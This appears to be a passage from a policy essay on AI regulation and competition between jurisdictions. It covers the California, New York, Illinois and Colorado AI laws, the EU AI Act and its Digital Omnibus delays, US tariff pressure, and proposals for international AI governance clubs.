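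None of these decisions changes what a model may do. A developer that moves its computing from Missouri to Texas still has the same users and must follow the same AI Act. A state could try to regulate training through the data centers on its territory, but companies would then build their next ones elsewhere. Existing data centers can't move, but this is mostly a problem for their owners, since a developer that rents its computers may be able to shift its next training run to another state when its contract allows.

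### OpenAI's charter

An ordinary AI company can reincorporate in another state as easily as Dell or ExxonMobil did. Whether a developer chooses Delaware or Nevada rarely matters to the public. OpenAI is an exception because it began as a charity, and the law does not let a charity's managers simply move its assets to a more convenient state.

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company, but it could not do so if the attorney general of Delaware, where it was chartered, or of California, where it had its headquarters, objected. They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also notify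 the attorneys general before major changes in its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

On paper, the power to stop a release goes further than anything in SB 53. But the officials got it only from OpenAI, at a time when the company needed their approval, and they could not demand the same from Google or Meta. The committee's members also belong to the organization they oversee, so the power's value depends on whether they would use it against OpenAI's commercial interests.

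### Investment and location

Nobody seems to have measured how AI rules affect where developers locate or where investors put their money. Abiri writes that investment flows toward regulated markets, but gives no measurements for AI. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that the Trump administration's deregulation might invite companies to shift operations to the United States. But most leading developers outside China were already there, for reasons that predate any AI law.

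Investment totals are a poor guide because a few huge deals dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. IT infrastructure appeared to take 65 percent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of this came from one investor country's deals, and the share fell to 28 percent when the calculation used only EU member countries. A researcher who compared totals before and after the AI Act might mostly be measuring whether one company had raised money that year. Europe's weakness also has other possible explanations. *Europe’s AI challenge is not regulation*, from the Finnish research organization VTT, points to the difficulty of getting usable data, partly because of uncertain privacy law but also because of missing technical standards and high costs.

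The nearest comparison is the GDPR, which also applies wherever the users are. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that after the law took effect in May 2018, young technology companies in the EU had fewer funding rounds, and raised less money in each, than the trend among American ones would predict. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps on the Google Play store left, and the number of new ones fell by half.

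A European company could not escape the GDPR by moving to Boston and selling to the same customers. But a young company usually sells at home first. A startup in Berlin has to comply from its first customer, while one in Boston can grow for years before it has any in Europe. A rule that applies based on where users are can therefore put local startups at a disadvantage even though it treats all sellers alike. Investors may respond by backing the American company, which could explain the investment result even if no firm moves.

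This finding probably applies to small AI companies, especially those that sell hiring or medical software under detailed rules. It applies much less well to the developers of the largest models. They sell worldwide almost from the start, they can spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in revenue, and there are too few of them for a statistical comparison. The GDPR studies also cover the short run and a law about personal data, so they can't show whether a duty to test frontier models would drive any developers away.

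## Which way AI rules have moved since 2023

When a rule covers products sold to local users, an AI developer can escape it only by giving up those users. A government with a large market therefore has fairly little reason to fear adopting strict AI rules, though it may be afraid to anyway.

In early 2023 few governments outside China had a law aimed at advanced AI models, so almost every law since then has made the rules stricter. But many of these laws are much weaker than the original bills. Cuts to existing rules would suggest a race to laxity. Regulatory chill would be expected to weaken or kill ambitious bills, although lobbying can do that too. If there is a California effect, later governments should be copying the strict rules of an earlier one.

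### California's two bills

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to protect these models from theft, be able to shut them down completely, and assess whether they could cause or enable mass casualties or similar harm. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required outside audits. A developer whose model caused harm could have had to pay up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

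Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which is a reason for a broader law. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, which is a reason for a narrower one. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about holding back innovation, but he did not mention companies leaving.

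OpenAI warned in a public letter that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state. The warning may have influenced Newsom, but nothing in the veto message confirms it.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate advanced models, and in 2025 Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, that drew on their report. The bill relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. Catastrophic risks under the bill include incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The bill doesn't set a minimum level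 of safety for models or let the state block a release.

SB 53 became weaker still as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns." Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that actually cause harm, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

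The experts' report can explain why California turned from safety requirements to disclosure, but not why it dropped the audits, since the experts had emphasized independent evaluation. Lobbying is a better explanation. In the letter the committee quotes, three business groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also complained that the bill exempted small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with powerful models. The quoted passages contain no threat to leave California. Swire thought well-organized firms would weaken rules even in a state with no competitors, and this looks like an example.

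Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the committee that the bill would formalize what it and many other leading developers already did, and that without the law they might have growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. Vogel's exporters wanted strict rules at home for much the same reason. But a law that mostly requires what the leading companies already do will not change their behavior much unless they would otherwise have stopped.

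Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents it as "a model for the nation to follow."

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing unsafe models and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to developers that spent heavily on computing, even if they earned little. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts how the two sides reached a stalemate and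 then a compromise, which Hochul signed in December. In March 2026, she signed the amendments that carried out the compromise.

New York's compromise uses California's text as its base. New York gave up the ban on unsafe releases, adopted California's revenue threshold, and cut the fines by 90 percent. But legislators kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. New York also created an office to oversee developers and gave it broad power to write further rules, a power California's agency lacks.

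Hochul justified the changes by saying that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also described the law as creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states." Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, and Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step away from patchwork policy. The wish for uniform rules and the wish for weaker ones both favored these changes, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. Hochul could have sought uniformity by asking California to adopt stricter rules, but California had already passed its law.

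Illinois went further with SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling to. The law combines California's framework with New York's deadline and penalties. It also requires an annual independent audit, which California's lawmakers had removed from SB 53.

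| Law | Who has the main duties | Incident reports due | Maximum penalty | Can it stop an unsafe release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Yes |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
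| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

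All three enacted laws define an advanced model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Illinois framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of such models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. This is one of the clearest cases of a change of government weakening AI rules, though the states have since restored much of what was lost.

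Later states mostly copied California, and exceeded it in a few places. IAPP's *The New Frontier* calls New York's alignment a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect." In Vogel's cases, though, the leading state raised other states' standards. California did this for New York, which had no law, but it also gave Hochul a respectable text with which to replace a stronger bill. That replacement resembles Magnuson's race to the middle, in which a state adopts another's law because it is already widely known. Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said some in industry had tried to treat SB 53 as the ceiling on AI safety. They only partly succeeded, because New York requires developers to report incidents within three days, while California allows fifteen. A developer that has already reported an incident to New York has little to gain by delaying its report to California.

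Illinois is the worst fit for a race to laxity. It acted third and added audits, which it would have had no reason to do if states were competing for AI developers by offering weak rules. Illinois does have few leading developers to lose, and companies elsewhere pay most of the cost, which could have led it to demand too much. But *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so they presumably didn't expect the audits to be ruinous.

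TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Later amendments specified auditors' qualifications and how they must protect company secrets. The Daily Herald reports that these changes answered concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. Auditors check only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company could pass by keeping weak promises. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, which helped shape the bill, made the same point when Pritzker signed it.

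Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. More states may follow, as CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and sees signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks. The Michigan bill has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have made much of the three-state model federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Congress did something similar in 1990, when it tightened national exhaust limits to match California's.

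### Colorado's retreat

Colorado weakened its 2024 act on AI discrimination. The original act required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used these systems also had to assess their effects every year.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act "with reservations," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and asked for changes before it took effect. In a letter to legislators quoted in The Colorado Sun (2024), he said he was "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry" driving technological progress in the state. He added that a patchwork of state rules could hinder innovation and competition.

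In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its AI act from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it repealed and replaced the act before companies had to comply with it. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, but still requires companies to disclose their use of automated systems and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong information about themselves and, in some cases, ask for a human to review the decision. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the law exempts many industries and doesn't let people sue.

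Colorado's rules on automated decisions are still stricter than they were in 2023, but much weaker than those it adopted in 2024. There is good evidence, including Polis's letter, that fear of losing business mattered. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* also reports that many people in the technology industry had said the original act would lead companies to avoid the state. That threat is more believable in Colorado than in California, which has more than six times as many people. A software company could give up its Colorado customers without losing much revenue.

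Other causes played a part. xAI's lawsuit, which the Justice Department supported, put the state under legal pressure, but it came in April 2026, nearly two years after Polis first asked for changes. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that even the act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been "a little bit ahead of" his time. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the change with wider worries about overregulation, which also appeared in Washington and Brussels. Governments that share a worry may loosen their rules at the same time without competing with one another.

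The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives more credit to Trump's executive order of December 2025, which it says rolled back or narrowed laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The dates don't support this very well, since Texas had narrowed its main AI bill before its governor signed it in June 2025, and Colorado had postponed its act before the order. The order may have sped up Colorado's final step.

States have meanwhile passed many narrower laws. In 2025 California and New York adopted rules on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Fourteen more states adopted such laws or similar ones in 2026, six of them under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). According to the Associated Press, legislators have generally replaced broad bills that governors considered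 too hard on the industry with more targeted ones.

A state has less reason to fear that a chatbot law will drive developers away than it would with a law like Colorado's original act. A developer can add a warning or an age check for one state's users at little cost, so it is unlikely to leave the state over such a law. Parents in every state also understand the harm. The contrast suggests that states have become less willing to regulate AI broadly but are quite willing to regulate it strictly where compliance costs little and the rule is popular.

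### Europe keeps the law and moves the dates

The EU has the broadest AI law of any large market. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, with no specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added such duties in 2023. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, France and Germany then successfully lobbied to weaken them, citing competitiveness. Both countries had young AI developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and worried that strict rules would leave these companies further behind American rivals. They had little worry that companies would move elsewhere.

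Even so, the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 is stricter on these models than the Commission had proposed. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If a developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model, a tenth of the American threshold, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can also be far larger. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

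A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of China's leading developers was among the first signatories.

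Signing the code is voluntary, and Chatham House calls it "highly contested" and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. But the underlying duties are binding. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies, so Meta's refusal to sign didn't exempt it from those duties.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and most were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a pause as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a version in May 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that it took effect on July 27.

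| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 | None |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | December 2026 | New |

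The Omnibus temporarily loosened the law on high-risk AI and permanently tightened it in another area. People in Europe will go without the high-risk protections for more than another year, but the duties remain in the statute and will start automatically unless the EU votes to change the law again.

The Commission's main stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires in general terms that a hiring system be accurate and that its risks be managed. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these requirements into detailed instructions by 2025 but missed the deadline. Several countries had also failed to appoint the authorities to oversee the rules. Without standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply, so some delay would have made sense even if Europe had no competitors. The length of the delay and the chief executives' letter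 suggest that worries about competitiveness mattered too.

If the EU postpones the duties again after the standards arrive, unready standards will no longer be a good explanation for the delay. Colorado also began by delaying its act, then repealed it three months after the original start date.

The EU has also abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages in court. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times that month that the EU was cutting rules to become more competitive, not because of pressure from the United States.

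### Other governments

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it puts extra duties on systems with a large effect on people's lives, but its fines are small and the government promised not to impose them for at least a year. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but sets no penalties if they don't. China has no comprehensive AI law, but it has kept adding binding rules, including one that has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

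The UK's Labour government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models. Chatham House says it has instead focused on attracting American investment and making the business environment more like that of the United States. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau resigned and Parliament closed its session, and the next government chose not to revive it in the same form. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk categories like Europe's in December 2024, but the lower house did not vote on it in 2025.

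Only the British case looks much like regulatory chill. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended, although the government then chose not to bring it back. Japan seems to have preferred a light approach from the start, rather than giving up strict rules it had wanted.

### Tariffs against digital rules

A government may also weaken its rules because another government threatens it. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations burdened American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and within days Canada dropped the tax.

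Kahler warned that a large market could also spread looser rules, and tariff threats are a blunt way of doing so. They put pressure on the EU through industries that have nothing to do with AI. The EU sold the United States roughly €530 billion of goods in 2024, so each additional percentage point of tariff would cost about €5 billion a year if trade stayed the same. A German carmaker may therefore want the EU to give way on AI rules even if it has no opinion on how OpenAI tests its models.

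The administration also applied this pressure to AI rules. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that American diplomats had written to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice. In a joint trade statement in August, the EU and US promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers," though the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. In November Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminum to changes in those laws. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called this "blackmail."

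Lutnick made his offer five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so it can't have caused the proposal, though the earlier threats might have. In the Omnibus, the EU kept the start date for the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, but gave extra time to companies that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European. A government mainly trying to please Washington would probably have done the reverse. The EU also went ahead with the code and has continued to enforce the Digital Markets Act against Apple and Google.

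Chatham House attributes the EU's shift toward competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash, and anxiety about growth. Industry pressure and anxiety about growth seem more important for the Omnibus. The digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose by more than 50 percent in four years, to a reported $175 million in 2025. But trade pressure could still have kept the EU from proposing stricter rules, and nobody can observe rules that were never proposed.

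### The forecast of a Brussels effect

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, soon to become president of the European Commission, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel called for an AI law that would do what the GDPR had done for privacy. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively concluded that parts of the AI Act would spread as the GDPR had, through both companies' products and other countries' laws.

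Siegmann and Anderljung build on Bradford's conditions. They thought a second version of some AI products would be expensive, because a developer might have to split the versions early in the design and then maintain both. They expected the strongest effect on high-risk products, which the Commission estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the European AI market, and named medical devices and some software for managing workers as likely cases. They expected a weaker effect on credit scoring, where companies already build different products for different regions.

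| Forecast in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will sell some EU-compliant high-risk products worldwide | Too early to tell, since the duties start in December 2027 |
| Developers of general-purpose models may also follow EU rules elsewhere | Possible, but many already published safety frameworks |
| Other countries will adopt some rules inspired by the EU | Partly right, with South Korea the clearest case |
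| China is more likely than the United States to copy the EU | Doubtful, since China mostly wrote its own rules and Colorado and California borrowed from Europe |
| The United States will not adopt stricter national rules than the EU | Right so far |
| California's AI rules might influence federal law | Right about draft bills, but Congress has passed none of them |

Chatham House judged in 2026 that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI." It says many governments that might have copied the EU have given up on binding rules, turned to other regional bodies, or sought closer relations with the United States or China. It also thinks investment now attracts governments more than comprehensive rules do, and that European officials have less credibility because Europe has few leading AI companies.

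This seems right about the AI Act as a whole, which no other large economy has copied, but some American states have adopted parts of it. According to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 "draws inspiration from" the Act, SB 1047, and the experts' report. New York and Illinois then copied California, so they may have adopted a little European law without consulting the Act itself. Colorado's 2024 act, one of the closest American imitations, used the EU's category of high-risk systems but has since been repealed.

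Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about companies is harder to judge. SB 53 and the EU's code both call for safety frameworks from developers, and one document can satisfy both. If a developer also publishes that document for American readers, they benefit from European law. But the California legislature noted that the major developers had already begun publishing such frameworks voluntarily. To find a Brussels effect, one would have to show that a company tests or discloses more in the United States than it would without the European law.

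The Omnibus has postponed the best test of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast. They were most confident about high-risk products, and no company has yet had to bring one into line with the Act. Once the duties apply, researchers could compare the hiring software an American company sells in Paris with what it sells in Chicago. If the two versions keep the same records and pass the same accuracy checks, and the company had not done this before, the forecast will have been right about that product. If the company sells a cheaper version in Chicago, Europe's rules will have protected applicants only in Europe.

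## Whether a single authority would set stricter AI rules

In the example of two states competing for factories, a federal floor at strictness 7 ended the race, but this depended on the assumption that the federal government would pick 7. A single authority has one less reason to be lax because no neighbor can undercut it, but other reasons remain, such as lobbying, a belief that the harms are small, or the need to win over governments that want weak rules. In the United States, several states have stricter rules on advanced AI than Congress has passed, and federal politicians have been trying to override them since 2025.

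### What a central body gains and loses

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, look for lessons in the history of other international agreements. They treat centralization as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization oversees most world trade, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

A central body can be more powerful, but it won't necessarily set stricter rules. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. No environmental body has comparable authority, and governments have sometimes undermined their own goals as a result. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. However, the WTO's power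 also made environmental treaties weaker, and a powerful AI body with lax rules might do the same to stricter agreements elsewhere.

Taking part in one body costs less than taking part in ten. Large AI companies can send people to every meeting, but poor countries and campaign groups can't, so fragmentation may leave industry with too little opposition. But a central body gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues think companies could capture either arrangement.

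Central bodies are slow to set up, especially when many countries take part. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. If governments had begun AI talks of that length when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the talks would finish in mid-2030.

A central body may also be brittle, unable to adapt when the problem changes. If it fails but survives, it can block better efforts. Separate bodies are less likely to fail all at once, and they sometimes learn to coordinate. The WTO grew out of many separate trade agreements, though this took decades. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They also warn that the real obstacle may be geopolitical. The WTO had American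 support, and a central AI body that powerful governments opposed might change very little.

### Breadth against depth

It is hard for an agreement to include many countries and also demand a lot from each. Cihon and colleagues call this the dilemma of breadth against depth, and their main example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with strong legal duties, so they wrote an agreement that the American president could join without the Senate, in which countries make pledges and review one another's progress. The weaker terms applied to every other country too, and President Trump later withdrew the United States anyway.

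Something similar happened with the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024. The United States wanted countries to be able to exclude private companies. The final text, which the United States signed, requires each country to address the risks from private companies but lets it choose how.

An agreement among fewer countries can set stricter rules. Suppose three countries want rules at strictness levels of 3, 5 and 7. An agreement that needs all three may end up at 4, while the two stricter countries might settle on 6 by themselves. The smaller agreement is an improvement if harm stays within the country that causes it, but if harm crosses borders, the agreement leaves out the country that most needed to change.

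Cihon and colleagues discuss getting around the dilemma by splitting a subject into several treaties, so that powerful countries can join some of them. This might work for military AI, where a country that rejects limits on autonomous weapons might still accept standards for testing them. It would be less useful if countries joined only the treaties whose requirements they already met.

### When cooperation stops a downward race

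Genschel and Plümper (1997), in *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation*, compare two attempts to stop a race to laxity in finance. One concerned bank capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. In 1982 Mexico announced that it couldn't pay interest on its debts, and regulators realized that many large banks had too little capital. But each regulator feared that a stricter rule would put its own country's banks at a disadvantage.

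Central bankers from the main financial countries tried to agree on a standard for bank capital, but their talks stalled. Swiss banks had capital worth about 7 percent of their assets, while French banks had less than 2 percent. In July 1986 the US Federal Reserve approached the Bank of England separately, and six months later the two announced a joint standard. They then persuaded Japan, which had seven of the world's ten largest banks, to join them, partly through a tacit threat to its banks' access to New York and London. The other countries could hardly resist all three, and they agreed to the Basel accord in July 1988. About 100 countries had adopted its rules by 1997.

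The other attempt was a 1989 proposal by the European Commission that every member of the European Community (EC) withhold 15 percent of the interest that savers earned as tax. Germany had just introduced such a tax but decided within months to abolish it because investors were moving their money abroad. Belgium cut its rate from 25 to 10 percent in 1990 to stop savings leaving for Luxembourg, which had no such tax. When Germany tried again in 1993, it collected 11 billion marks instead of the projected 24 billion. Britain and Luxembourg opposed a common tax, and the EC failed to agree on one in 1989 and again when Belgium and Germany revived the plan.

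The EC was a much stronger institution than the club of central bankers, so institutional strength doesn't explain the result. Genschel and Plümper point instead to the size of the smallest group that can gain by acting alone, and to whether that group's success makes outsiders more eager to join. The made-up numbers below show what a country, one of ten, gains or loses by being strict or lax, compared with when all ten are lax.

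| Other countries that are strict | Bank capital: strict | Bank capital: lax | Interest tax: strict | Interest tax: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 18 |

Three countries that adopt the capital rule together each gain 1 point, so they can start without the rest. Each would still do slightly better by cheating on the other two, which is why they need an agreement. Once five countries are strict, a sixth does better by joining them. Countries that adopt the tax gain only once there are eight of them, and holding out becomes more attractive with each new member. The last tax haven would get 18 points by staying out, but only 3 by joining.

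The difference was that no international bank could do without all three of New York, London and Tokyo, whereas savers could put their money almost anywhere. Credit rating agencies also began to use the Basel standard, so banks with little capital had to pay more to borrow. In poorer countries, large banks and regulators wanted a good reputation with foreign investors and regulators, according to *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020).

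The same reasoning applies to Vogel's California effect. If one country can gain by tightening its rules alone, it can do so without waiting for others, and they may follow. Cooperation matters when no country would gain by acting alone.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, thinks "cooperation" is the wrong word for much of the harmonization of financial rules, because the dominant financial centers often made decisions that other countries had to accept. In her view, how a dominant center's rule spreads depends on whether other countries want to copy it and whether lax rules in those countries would harm the dominant center.

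| Do others want to copy the rule? | Does their laxity harm the leader? | Example | What Simmons expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bank capital | Others follow because of market pressure, and an international body helps them |
| No | Yes | Money laundering | The leader applies political pressure, often through an international body |
| Yes | No | Accounting rules for companies that sell shares | Others follow without a strong international body |
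| No | No | None given here | Rules stay different |

Money laundering resembles the tax case, since a country that does not check where money comes from attracts more of it as other countries start checking. The United States first threatened foreign banks on its own, with little success. In 1989 a group of rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which reviews its members' laws and publicly criticizes countries that fall short. Turkey changed its law significantly after the task force sanctioned the country. But progress was slow, and Simmons found in 2001 that much of Asia had still not made money laundering a crime.

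Rules on hiring software probably don't need a strong international body, because most of the harm is local. Safety rules for the most capable models look more like money laundering rules, because a lax country can harm everyone and may attract more developers as other countries become stricter. This could change if banks and hospitals refused to buy untested models, much as lenders came to avoid banks with little capital.

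The smallest useful group for AI safety may contain only the United States and China, where most leading developers are based. The two are each other's main rivals, so they may not find it easier to agree than eight countries would on a tax. Simmons also assumes that the dominant country wants the strict rule, whereas the current American government opposes international AI regulation.

### Floors, ceilings, uniform rules and clubs

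How a central rule affects strictness also depends on its design. A club here means a group of countries that share a minimum standard and restrict trade with outsiders. In the table, three countries would choose strictness levels of 3, 5 and 7 on their own.

| Design | Laxest country | Middle country | Strictest country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common rule | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Floor at 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5.3 |
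| Ceiling at 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Uniform rule at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Club at 6, laxest stays out | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Club at 6, laxest joins | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |

For a dangerous model that can spread anywhere, the laxest country's rule matters more than the average rule. By that measure, a uniform rule at 5 is better than a floor at 4. The club is either the best design or no better than having no common rule. For biased hiring software, a uniform rule takes protection away from people in the strictest country.

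A floor may do more than the table shows, because it might let the strictest country go to 8 if fear of competitors had kept it from doing so. But unless a higher government can impose the floor, the laxest country has to agree to it, as with the EU's common rules on factory processes.

A ceiling can only lower strictness or leave it unchanged. This can still be an improvement where a rule is too strict, as it might be in a state without AI developers. A uniform rule is both a floor and a ceiling, and any mistake in it applies everywhere. Bank capital rules let banks hold little capital against mortgage securities that looked safe, and in 2008 banks in both America and Europe lost heavily on them.

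### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for an AI club. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The organization would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. For example, countries might have to license any model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. National regulators would deal with the developers, so governments would not have to open their companies' secrets to foreign inspectors.

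The scheme would work as follows:

1. A group of countries agrees on minimum standards and sets up the organization.
2. The organization certifies the countries that meet them.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones.
4. They can also stop exporting specialized chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
5. To keep its certificate, a country may have to write these trade restrictions into its own law.

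In many treaties, every member would rather leave it to others to punish an offender. The last step is meant to solve this problem, because a country that fails to enforce the restrictions could lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the club harder to start. If an important market left, other members might also stop enforcing the restrictions.

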